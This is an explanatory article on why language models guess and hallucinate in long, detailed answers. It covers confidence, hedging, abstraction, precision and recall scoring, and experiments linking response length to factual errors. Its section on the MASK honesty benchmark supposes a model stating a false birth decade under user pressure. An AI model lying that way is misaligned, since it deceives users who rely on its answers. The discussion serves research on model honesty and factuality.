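# Why language models guess in long, detailed answers, and how training produces hedging

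## Claims, confidence and the forms an uncertain answer can take

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false, and the false parts usually read like the true ones. Researchers call these errors hallucinations. A long, detailed answer can contain dozens of separate claims, and a model rarely has equally good grounds for all of them. How it handles the doubtful ones depends a good deal on how its developers train and test it.

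Suppose a user types in the name of a little-known chemist and asks for a 500-word account of her life. The model has no web search, so whatever it writes about her has to come from its training. Suppose also that an observer could see the probability the model gives to each thing it might write. Made-up numbers will do:

| Possible statement | Probability the model gives it |
|---|---|
| She was a chemist (profession) | 0.95 |
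| She was born in the 1920s (birth decade) | 0.90 |
| She studied at a certain university | 0.80 |
| A certain professor was her doctoral adviser | 0.50 |
| She was born on 14 March 1921 (exact birth date) | 0.05 |

Each row is a claim, meaning the smallest statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. Ordinary sentences contain several claims. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses a sentence about Amelia Earhart that gives her nationality, profession and date of birth. A model could be confident that she was an aviator but unsure of the day she was born. If the sentence "She was a chemist born on 14 March 1921" contains one claim with a probability of 0.95 and another with a probability of 0.05, the whole sentence cannot be more probable than 0.05.

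### Five things that can happen to the birth date

The model can simply state the date, in the same tone it uses for the profession. The reader then gets a precise date with no sign that it is nineteen times more likely to be wrong than right.

The model can instead write "born in the 1920s". Replacing a claim with a less specific one that is more likely true is called abstraction. Here it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.90, but the answer is less precise, since a decade leaves about 3,650 possible days. Goren and colleagues measure this kind of loss of precision by counting how many people a claim would fit. Their score is 1 − log(people who fit) / log(all people), which is 0 for a claim that fits everybody and 1 for a claim that fits one person. Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, 20,313 of them born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39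 and "born in England" 0.28.

Sometimes an answer loses little by leaving out a detail. In February 2023 Google's chatbot Bard stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Such pictures had existed for nearly two decades, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention. If Bard had said only that the telescope had taken pictures of such a planet, the statement would have been true and still useful.

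A hedge keeps the date but marks it as uncertain, with a word like "probably" or "perhaps". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) draws its account of hedges from the linguists Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that they make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy, and Fraser, who held that they let speakers show how far they commit themselves to its truth. It is hard to find a hedge weak enough for a confidence of 0.05. "She was probably born on 14 March 1921" is badly wrong at that level, and even "might" is too strong. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people's ratings of the sentence "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021" range from 45 to 65 on a scale of 0 to 100. Wording that suits 0.05 would be more like "one possible date is 14 March 1921, but it is very likely wrong", though a reader may then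 wonder why the date is included. Hedging every claim doesn't help either. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that uniform hedging carries no signal, so the reader could not tell whether the date or the profession was less certain.

If the model omits the date, the biography begins with her studies and has one fewer error. But the reader cannot see that a date was left out, which may have happened because the model had no reliable information or because the date did not fit into 500 words.

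Finally, the model can abstain, for instance with "I don't know her date of birth". This tells the reader what to look up, but it also omits the decade, which the model was 0.90 confident of. Abstaining from the whole request loses far more, because it also omits the profession and the university. A sensible writer would probably combine two of the options: "She was born in the 1920s; I don't know the exact date." *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a ranking from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that puts a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. The combined answer fits awkwardly into this ranking, which has no place for an answer that is correct but coarse.

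People face the same choice whenever they answer from memory. *Conversational pragmatics* (Martín-Luengo, Luna and Shtyrov, 2023) describes a speaker who judges how likely a candidate answer is to be right and how informative it is, then reports it, withholds it or changes it. How likely and how informative the answer must be depends on the setting. In a job interview it may be safer to give only answers one is sure of, while a witness in court is under pressure to tell everything. Witnesses also use abstraction. In an example from *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, a witness who would earlier have reported a "green sport jacket" may report only a "jacket" once the memory has faded.

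### How a model writes and how developers train it

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, so a 500-word biography is roughly 700 tokens. At each step the model uses all the text so far, including the user's request, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

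Suppose the text so far is "She was born on". The model might give "14" a probability of 0.25 as the next token, then "March" 0.5, then "1921" 0.4 (treating each as a single token). The probability of that whole date is the product, 0.05. The other 0.95 is spread over other continuations, most of them other dates. Sampling has to pick one continuation, which is partly why a request for detail commits a model to specifics. Repeated sampling can produce different answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers behind the work, all of them wrong. As *A practical risk framework for large language model use* puts it, the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts.

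The probabilities come from training, and the first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers have the model predict each next token in a collection of text, trillions of tokens long, and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to give the token that came next a higher probability. Nobody labels the sentences true or false, as OpenAI notes, so the model gets examples of fluent language with no errors marked. If the text included a page about the chemist, the parameters may retain some trace of it. After pretraining, the model can continue text but isn't yet an assistant, and it may well follow a question with more questions.

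Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training the model to predict good answers to sample requests, many of them written by people. Then they have the model write answers, give each a reward, and adjust the parameters so that highly rewarded answers become more probable. Some rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution. Others come from human judgement, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

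People cannot rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers build a reward model to score the answers instead. They show people two answers to the same request, such as two biographies of the chemist, one with a full birth date and one with only the decade of birth, and record which one each person prefers. The reward model learns from many such choices to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people picked. Developers then train the assistant on these scores. Because the scores predict what raters would choose, they reflect whether the birth date is right only to the extent that raters knew the date or looked it up.

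### Measuring confidence and accuracy

Confidence is the probability a model gives to a claim being true, such as 0.80 for the university. Researchers can measure it from the model's internals, such as the token probabilities above, by asking the question a hundred times and counting how often the model names the same university, or by asking the model to put a percentage on its own answer. These methods can give different results in a real model, but the chemist's numbers are for a case where they all agree.

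A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the claims it gives a confidence of 0.80, across many chemists and universities, about 80% should be true. Calibration is a property of a whole collection of claims, so nobody can establish it from one university. It also doesn't ensure that a model gives more confidence to the claims it is more likely to get right. The average confidence in the chemist's profession, university, adviser and exact birth date is 0.575. A model that gave 0.575 to every claim of these four kinds, and was right 57.5% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but it would be as confident about her birth date as about her profession. Yona and colleagues use the term "discrimination" for the ability this model lacks, which is giving higher confidence to right claims than to wrong ones.

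To grade a whole answer, researchers count claims. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, use two fractions:

- factual precision = claims in the answer that the evidence supports / all claims in the answer
- factual recall = facts on a reference list that the answer covers / all facts on the list

To measure precision, a language model splits the answer into claims, and another step compares each claim with retrieved documents and labels it supported, contradicted or not supported. Only supported claims count towards precision, so a true claim about an obscure person such as the chemist lowers the score if no document confirms it. Measuring recall also requires a list of what a good answer should contain. To build this list, Jafari and colleagues extract facts from the retrieved documents, rate each from 1 to 5 on both its relevance to the request and how central it is to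 the topic, and keep the highest-rated facts. They can also weight recall by these ratings, so that omitting a person's profession lowers recall more than omitting a minor detail.

Suppose the reference list for the chemist has four facts (profession, university, adviser and exact birth date) and that documents exist to confirm every true claim. Stating all four claims gives 0.95 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.05 = 2.30 true ones on average. Other versions of the answer come out like this:

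| What the answer contains | Expected precision | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|
| Profession, university, adviser, exact date | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Profession, university, adviser, decade | 78.8% | 56.3% |
| Profession, university, adviser | 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Profession, university | 87.5% | 43.8% |

Dropping the date raises precision by more than seventeen points and lowers recall by about one. Dropping the adviser as well raises precision by about as much as it lowers recall. Precision alone would favour the shortest answer in the table. *FActScore* (2023), a widely used method for scoring precision claim by claim, acknowledges that a model may score higher if it writes fewer facts. Giving only the decade adds nothing to recall, because the list has the exact date, though most readers would surely prefer "the 1920s" to a blank.

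### Guesses, hallucinations and lies

A guess is a specific claim that a model states although it gives the claim a low chance of being right. The birth date at 0.05 is a guess, and the profession at 0.95 is not. The adviser at 0.50 is a borderline case, and whether to include the name depends on how much harm a wrong one would do. A guess can still rest on some evidence. Kalai and colleagues count 364 wrong birthdays for each right one even when the year does not matter, and a day picked at random from the 1920s would match the chemist's full date far less often. A date with a 0.05 chance of being right is about two hundred times more likely to be correct than that random pick.

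A hallucination is a plausible false statement produced by a model. A guess is a claim that has little support when the model writes it, whether or not it turns out to be true. If a model states twenty birth dates, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.05, about nineteen will be hallucinations and one will be a correct guess. Hallucinations also occur without guessing, since about one in twenty of the claims a model makes with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.95 will be false. The reader gets no more warning of these than of the false guesses.

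Definitions of hallucination differ on whether the confidence a model expresses matters. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, defines it as any false information a model outputs. Yona and colleagues want to reserve the word for confident errors, so that a wrong date with a suitable hedge would no longer count. Their definition covers the errors that harm readers most, but counting hallucinations then depends on judging the wording. The broader definition is easier to apply, and hedging can be recorded separately.

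The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement may turn out to be true. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner sends his captors to what he thinks is the wrong hiding place, but the man they are looking for happens to be there. The prisoner still lied under this definition. Leaving something out is not lying because it involves no statement, so a biography of the chemist can omit the birth date without lying.

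*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty, applies the definition to AI models. It establishes a model's belief by asking about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and counts a lie when the model states something else under pressure. If the neutral answers disagree, it records that the model has no belief and counts no lie. A model would almost certainly be recorded as having no belief about the chemist's birth date, because three neutral questions would very likely produce three different dates. It would have a belief about the decade, though. If it answers "the 1920s" every time but writes "the 1940s" when a user has a reason to want her younger, it is lying by this standard.

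Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* argues for a stricter view, on which an assertion is insincere enough to be a lie once the speaker considers it more likely to be false than true. Stating the university flatly at a probability of 0.80 passes this test, though it overstates the speaker's confidence. Stating the birth date at 0.05 falls far short, and a human biographer who printed a date on those odds without comment would be expected to justify it. The two views differ on whether spreading the other 0.95 across thousands of dates amounts to believing that this one is wrong. The traditional definition also requires intent to deceive, and a probability of 0.05 is no evidence that the model was trying to make anyone believe a falsehood.

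## Why a request for detail forces a model to commit

The chemist's biography could do without her exact birth date. A request for 500 words makes the date harder to leave out, for reasons that fit into a short argument:

1. The request fixes a length or a level of detail.
2. The facts the model holds firmly run out before the answer gets there.
3. The model cannot look up the rest.
4. Vaguer, hedged or shorter text counts as failing the request.

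If all four premises are true, the model has to state details it is unsure of. The five facts listed for the chemist fit into about 60 words. If a biography makes about one checkable claim every dozen words, a 500-word biography makes about forty, so the model has to add about thirty-five claims beyond those five facts.

### From a spread of dates to one date

The model's probabilities for possible birth dates describe its uncertainty quite well, but the sentence in the biography can give only one date. Suppose the most probable date is 14 March 1921, with a probability of 0.05. If the software always chose the most probable date, every draft would give that same date, but it would still have a 0.95 chance of being wrong.

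The commitment often starts a word or two before the detail itself. After "She was born", the model can continue with "in the 1920s" or with the name of a town. After "She was born on", nearly every natural continuation is a day, so the word "on" has already ruled out answering with just a decade. Kalai and colleagues use the same opening to show how a pretrained model may fabricate a birthday that its training text never contained. OpenAI warns against overemphasizing word-by-word generation, since people also speak one word at a time. It attributes the errors to training, which fits a model to the statistics of text, and says they would arise with other ways of generating words too.

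Templates require more details than sentences do. A table has a cell for each person's date of birth, a timeline needs a year for every event, and a citation needs a title and page numbers even when the model is sure only of the author. When OpenAI's researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, they got three wrong titles, along with years they hadn't asked for (2002, 2005 and 2007). The right year was 2001. An acronym is also a template, because it needs a word for each letter. When Kalai and colleagues asked what PGGB stands for, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Both answers are wrong, but they fit the letters. Claude's answer, "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", doesn't.

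A model can write a wrong detail because it never had the right one, or it can have the right one and still write something else. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes a way to tell which happened. The researchers gave trivia questions to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and told it to answer in a complete sentence. They then tracked the total probability of all tokens expressing the right answer, up to the point where the sentence named an answer. If that total stays low throughout, the model never had the answer. The probability of the single token the model wrote is much less informative. In the chemist's case, a wrong birth date would mostly mean that the model never had the right one, because no date ever had much probability. A wrong university would mean that the model had the right one but wrote another, since it gives the right one a probability of 0.80 and sampling still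 picks another about one time in five.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so in principle they could try out a date and then drop it. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), standard generation doesn't do this reliably, because the model bases its answer on all of the reasoning and treats every step equally, however doubtful. A birth date that starts as a guess in the reasoning can then appear in the biography as a fact. The paper proposes rating the reliability of each step and using only the reliable ones in the answer.

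### Why more specific claims are less probable

A claim cannot be more probable than another claim it implies. Anyone born on 14 March 1921 was born in 1921, and anyone born in 1921 was born in the 1920s. The decade is therefore correct whenever the exact date is, and it is also correct for thousands of other dates. A model might assign a probability of 0.05 to the date, 0.35 to the year and 0.90 to the decade. If its probabilities are consistent, they can stay the same as the claim gets vaguer, but they cannot fall.

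The rule applies only when one claim implies the other. A model can assign a higher probability to Einstein's exact birthday than to the decade in which an obscure village priest was born, so precision alone doesn't show that a claim is a guess.

OpenAI contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. A guess made with no information has a 1 in 365 chance of being right if it names a day, and about a 1 in 4 chance if it names a season. A model could name a day and attach an honest probability, but OpenAI points out that this can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th".

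Bard's error about the James Webb Space Telescope came from one such step. In a Google advertisement, a user asked which of the telescope's discoveries would suit a nine-year-old. Bard gave three answers, and *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion* confirms that two of them, both about galaxies, were correct. The third was the claim about the "very first pictures". Webb had photographed a planet outside the solar system, HIP 65426 b, but the Very Large Telescope in Chile had photographed another in 2004. Adding "first" turned a claim about one telescope into a claim about every earlier telescope too, which is much easier to get wrong. The error probably didn't cause all of the $100 billion fall in the company's value, since Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, also mention a company event that failed to impress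 investors.

### Forty claims at 95%

If each of the forty claims in the biography has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the expected number of errors is 40 × 0.05 = 2. The chance of no errors is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

| Claims, each 95% likely to be true | Expected errors | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 20 | 1 | 36% |
| 40 | 2 | 13% |
| 80 | 4 | 2% |

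If each of N claims has an error rate of ε, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − ε)^N. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives this formula for chains of reasoning and shows that it is at most e^(−εN). The two values are close when the error rate is small, so the chance of a flawless answer depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, εN. With two expected errors, that chance is about 13%, whether the answer contains forty claims at 95% accuracy or two hundred at 99%. To have a 90% chance of getting all forty claims right, the model would need about 99.7% accuracy on each.

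How much it matters that only 13% of the forty-claim biographies are error-free depends on how much damage one error does. A wrong step in a chain of reasoning can spoil the conclusion, but a biography that names the wrong adviser may still name the right university. OpenAI's theory covers requests like "Write a biography about..." by counting a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues keep this rule in their 2026 version. The rule suits their mathematics, which divides plausible responses into valid ones and errors, but it treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is entirely invented. By this rule, 87% of the forty-claim biographies are errors, even though 95% of their claims are true. OpenAI acknowledges that for open-ended answers it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination, depending on the number of errors.

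Real claims vary in certainty. Suppose 36 of the 40 claims each have a 0.99 probability of being correct and the other four have 0.59. The average is still 0.95 and the expected number of errors is still 2, but the chance of a flawless answer drops to about 8%. The four weak claims account for 1.64 of the two expected errors. Without them, the biography has 0.36 expected errors and a 70% chance of having none. A request for more detail is closer to this uneven case, because a writer who starts with the best-known facts gets to the weak ones last. The extra length then lowers accuracy per claim more than the table suggests.

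Errors also come in groups. If the model mixes up the chemist with a namesake, it may get her university, her adviser and her birth date wrong together. Forty claims that are each right 95% of the time average two errors whether or not the errors are grouped, but grouping can greatly raise the chance of an answer with no errors. If all forty claims were always right or wrong together, 95% of biographies would have no errors and 5% would have forty.

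The expected number of errors also depends on whether the 95% applies to every claim or only to claims with no errors before them. Suppose a claim's chance of being right drops to 80% once the text contains an error. The chance of a flawless biography is still 13%, because the lower rate applies only after an error, but the expected number of errors rises from 2 to about 5.4.

There is good evidence that errors lead to more errors. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models on tasks whose long answers have exactly one correct version. When 15% of the items so far were wrong, the models got only about half of the later ones right. This might only mean that hard problems produce errors throughout, so the researchers also edited the models' answers. They used a task in which the model replaces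 each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, A with T and C with G, so an earlier mistake doesn't change what the next letter should be. Adding mistakes to the earlier letters made the next one more likely to be wrong. Correcting earlier mistakes helped, but by less. Length had a separate effect, which levelled off. Swapping letters is very different from recalling facts about a chemist, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

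*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found an even sharper departure from independence on repetitive tasks. Models were almost perfect up to a certain length, beyond which the share of fully correct answers fell to zero faster than independent errors would predict. Since a single wrong step rules out a fully correct answer, later steps must have become less reliable even when every earlier step was correct.

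*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues in the other direction, against people who apply the formula to every token. An error rate of 0.1% per token would give a 700-token biography only a 50% chance of being flawless. But most tokens become easier to predict as the text grows, and only about 5% to 10% depend on distant context. The paper therefore uses two error rates, a high one for k key tokens and a low one for the rest:

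P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Long answers can stay reliable if k, the number of decisions, grows slowly with the length n. This is a fair objection to judging reliability by counting tokens, but a weaker one to counting claims. Each new fact about the chemist is a new decision, so k grows roughly in proportion to the detail the user asks for.

### How far the premises hold

A model can meet a word count without guessing. IFEval, a widely used test of how well models follow instructions, includes tasks such as writing "a 300+ word summary" of a Wikipedia page. Kalai and colleagues think it unlikely that "I don't know" would pass, but a model can still reach 300 words by repeating itself or describing the background. It could fill much of the chemist's biography with the state of chemistry in her day. A request for particulars about her life, with dates and names, rules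 out this kind of padding.

Whether a model runs out of facts it can recall reliably depends on the subject. Einstein's birthday appears so often in training text that models seldom get it wrong, and a model may be able to write 500 words about him without running out of such facts. For the chemist, it runs out within a paragraph.

Many chatbots can now search the web, which makes the third premise false for a large share of requests. OpenAI cites several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. Search doesn't eliminate them, partly because some facts, such as an unlisted birthday, aren't recorded anywhere a search could reach. A system can also search badly or overlook what it finds. Even Bard may not have been working from memory alone, since Business Insider reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had described it as drawing on information from the internet.

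Research agents, which search the web and then write long reports, give a better idea of what happens when search falls short. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by a team at the electronics company OPPO, used language models and human experts to classify the failures in about 1,000 such reports. The most common failure, at 19% of the total, was professional-looking content with no support, such as made-up methods or references, and it tended to occur with poor retrieval. Redundant padding, the harmless way to fill a report, made up only 2.5%. These are shares of failures, not of reports, so they don't show how often an agent fabricates something. They suggest that an agent without enough material is more likely to invent some than to pad.

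The fourth premise, that a vaguer or shorter answer counts as failing, is a matter of norms and training, and without it the "must" in the conclusion would not follow. OpenAI illustrates this with a question-and-answer database combined with a calculator. The system can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it avoids guessing only by failing almost every request for detail, including the one about the chemist.

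Some scoring rules penalize an unhelpful answer more than one with factual errors. WildBench, a test based on real users' chats, gives 5 or 6 points out of 10 to a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that gives the user no meaningful help. Kalai and colleagues note that "I don't know" may therefore score below an answer with invented facts.

Changing the wording of a request doesn't necessarily change what the model does. OpenAI's researchers asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and it guessed wrong each time. Training can have a larger effect. In *Factuality on Demand* (2026), researchers made training examples by removing just enough low-confidence detail from answers to meet a stated level of accuracy. At the strictest level, 23.6% of the trained model's answers contained only verified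 facts. Without this training, the same model produced no such answers, even when given the same instruction.

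## What experiments show about length and accuracy

If long answers make a model go beyond the facts it knows well, asking for more words should lower accuracy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, for biographies of 183 people, some far better known than others, and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. Each request came in five versions that differed only in whether they asked for around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words.

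Checking the answers by hand would have meant looking up tens of thousands of claims, so the researchers built an automatic checker. A language model compares each claim with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support the claim, the model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own ("the film" becomes the film's title), runs one Google search and compares the claim with the results. A claim that fails both steps counts as an error. The search helps because an actor's Wikipedia page may not list the directors of his films. Three people with full internet access also checked 786 claims from biographies, and the checker agreed with their majority verdict on 89.3% of them. FActScore, which uses a single Wikipedia page, agreed on 70.0%.

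For biographies, factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. The people in the biography set may be harder to write about accurately. *IUQ* (2026) found the same gap between two similar sets of requests, and suggests this is because one consists mainly of biographies of lesser-known people while the other covers popular topics.

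The checker disagrees with people on about 11% of claims, which is more than the four-point fall. If its mistakes are equally common at every length, they change all the percentages but not the trend. However, a long biography probably contains more details that are true but too obscure for the checker to confirm, and these could account for part of the fall.

### Error rates and error counts

The figure of 90.5% is an average over the whole 500-word biography, so it understates how much weaker the added text is. Suppose that claims are spread evenly over the words, that the answers have the requested lengths, and that the long biography contains the claims of the short one or others just as accurate. The precision of the added 400 words is then

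(500 × 90.5% − 100 × 94.5%) / 400 = 89.5%

The same calculation with the 200-word figure splits up the added text:

| Part of a 500-word biography | Derived precision |
|---|---|
| First 100 words | 94.5% |
| Next 100 words | 89.9% |
| Last 300 words | 89.4% |

Nearly all of the drop in precision comes in the second hundred words, and the text added after that is about equally reliable. A small error in the published percentages would move these rough figures by a point or so. Still, GPT-4o seems to have a small stock of very reliable facts about most people and a much larger stock of fairly reliable ones. A separate test by Zhao and colleagues fits this pattern, with precision of 97.1% for the first sentence and 92.0% for the second.

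A four-point fall sounds modest, but the number of errors grows much faster. With one claim per dozen words, a 100-word biography has about eight claims and a 500-word one about forty:

| | 100 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 7.6 | 36.2 |
| Errors | 0.4 | 3.8 |

The long biography has nearly nine times as many errors as the short one. Most of them come from its length, since forty claims at the short biography's error rate would contain 2.2 errors. Its lower precision adds another 1.6. It also has almost 29 more true claims, and whether those are worth 3.4 more false ones depends on what the biography is for.

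Many studies that link length to hallucination count answers with at least one error. Longer answers have more chances to contain an error, so the share of such answers can rise with length even if accuracy per claim doesn't fall. For example, *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, found that answers with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters and those without averaged 402. Among the longest fifth of answers, 97.3% contained a hallucination. For short, targeted questions, length did not predict hallucination.

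Models can rank in the opposite order depending on whether errors are counted per item or per answer. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invent the names of software packages when they write code. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest error rate per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per answer (2.15%), mainly because it refused nearly a third of the requests. In long fiction, *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that the number of contradictions rises roughly in proportion to length, as it would if the error rate were constant. The correlation between length and contradictions was 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp but only 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

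The model often determines the length of its answer, which also makes it hard to tell whether length causes errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that the length of an answer to a short factual question predicts hallucination about as well as some sophisticated detectors do. But a model may write more because it lacks the answer. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the length themselves.

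### Why precision falls

Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations:

- error propagation: an early mistake causes later ones
- long context: the more text the model has already written, the harder it is to stay accurate
- facts exhaustion: the model uses its more reliable facts first and then has to turn to doubtful ones

They tested all three on biographies. For error propagation, they marked each claim 1 if it was an error and 0 if it was supported, and computed how strongly claims k places apart in the same answer are correlated:

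r_k = Σ(x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ(x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the mark of claim t and x̄ is the average mark for that answer. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. With an overall error rate of 9.5%, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim has a 19% chance of being wrong after an error and a 9% chance after a correct claim. But most claims follow correct ones, so even if the correlation came entirely from mistakes causing further mistakes, removing it would only lower the error rate from 9.5% to about 8.6%.

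They also changed the facts in the first sentence of each biography (Harrison Ford's date of birth went from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943) and had GPT-4o write the rest. The precision of the first sentence dropped from 97.1% to 83.0%, as intended. The second sentence went from 92.0% to 91.5%, and everything after the first sentence went from 90.8% to 91.2%. The altered biographies also had slightly fewer claims after the opening, 58.6 on average against 60.4, so GPT-4o may have left out some details. This is good evidence that a wrong opening doesn't make the rest of a biography much less accurate. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of mistakes, because the rest of an actor's biography depends very little on whether he was born in 1942 or 1943.

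In a test of long context, a few hundred words of earlier text made practically no difference to precision. Each prompt requested a section of 100 to 500 words on a person's early life or personal life, followed by a 200-word section on their career, and only the career section was checked. Its precision was 92.50% after about 100 words on early life and 92.26% after about 400. When the first section was about personal life, precision rose slightly, from 92.49% to 92.79%.

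The test of facts exhaustion compared 400-word answers on one topic with 400-word answers split evenly between two. In the one-topic condition, GPT-4o wrote one answer on a person's early life and another on their career. In the two-topic condition, it wrote two answers that each spent 200 words on early life and 200 on career, one in each order. The conditions therefore matched in topics and total word count, and differed only in how deeply each answer covered a topic.

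| Topics | One topic per answer | Two topics per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early life and career | 86.02% | 88.27% |
| Early life and personal life | 82.49% | 85.35% |

Answers covering two topics had higher precision than equally long answers covering one, by 2.25 to 2.86 points for every pair tested. Neither length nor the amount of preceding text can explain this gap. Having to say a lot about a narrow subject lowers accuracy. General biographies of 500 words support the same explanation, with a precision of 90.5%, well above the 82.49% for the shorter answers on early and personal life.

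Facts exhaustion probably isn't the whole explanation, though. In one of the paper's own examples, a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he served as Chief Justice in Andhra Pradesh from February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrote that he rose to that post in 2009, which the checker marked as an error. The model hadn't run out of facts about the appointment, since it had given a different date in the shorter version.

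ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, studied this kind of slip in 16 small open models. They wrote five factual questions on each of 600 topics, half of them popular and half obscure, and asked the questions either one at a time or all five together. Here the model can't choose its safest facts, because the questions fix what it has to state. For about a quarter of the facts, a model was right in one format and wrong in the other, and usually it was the single question that it got right. Within the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. That steep decline may partly reflect the questions themselves, since whoever writes five questions about a topic may well start with the easier ones. The comparison between single and combined questions doesn't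 have this problem.

Zhao and colleagues changed only the requested length, and GPT-4o's precision fell, which supports a causal claim about that one model. They say that their results may not apply to models that follow length instructions less well, and that they can't look inside the model to see which facts it has left. The size of the fall and the balance between facts exhaustion and the other causes could easily differ in other models.

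Their design would also be hard to extend to very long answers. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a writing task with 100 sections. GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average, about 5% of the requested length, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 176. At that scale, the requested length is a poor guide to how much text there is to check.

### When an early mistake binds later text

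An older experiment seems to contradict the finding that errors barely propagate. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The questions asked whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Over 95% of the time, the models began with "Yes" or "No" before working anything out. GPT-4 got only 16.6% of the answers right and supported its wrong answers with false claims. In one case it wrote that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685, and 9677 is prime.) Asked separately, it said 13 is not a factor. When the models were asked separately about the false claims they had used as support, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

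The two results are compatible, because an early mistake leads to more mistakes when later text has to justify it or build on it. If an answer wrongly says that 9677 isn't prime, the natural next sentence names a factor, and any factor it names will be false. In the chemist's biography, a wrong birth date would probably not affect later sentences, but a wrong university could well lead to the wrong adviser and the wrong city.

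Zhang and colleagues also found that models made fewer errors when told to think step by step before answering. Errors on the senator questions disappeared, and error rates fell to at most about 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Reasoning models now do this routinely, so they mostly avoid committing to a wrong answer in the first word. A mistake in the reasoning can still lead to others. GPT-4's remaining wrong answers nearly always contained a false claim that it would have rejected if asked about it separately.

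A more recent experiment makes the mechanism less certain. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers in which one of three models stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but it fell just as much when they substituted a different wrong fact, so the drop is not strong evidence of propagation. When asked the question again on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases, so they weren't failing to use knowledge they had, as GPT-4 apparently was with its factors.

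Selection may explain part of the drop. The researchers picked answers in which later claims built on an error, and a fresh continuation of such an answer is likely to look better whatever comes before it. They raise a similar possibility, that some of the later errors were independent fabrications that a new opening happens to make less common.

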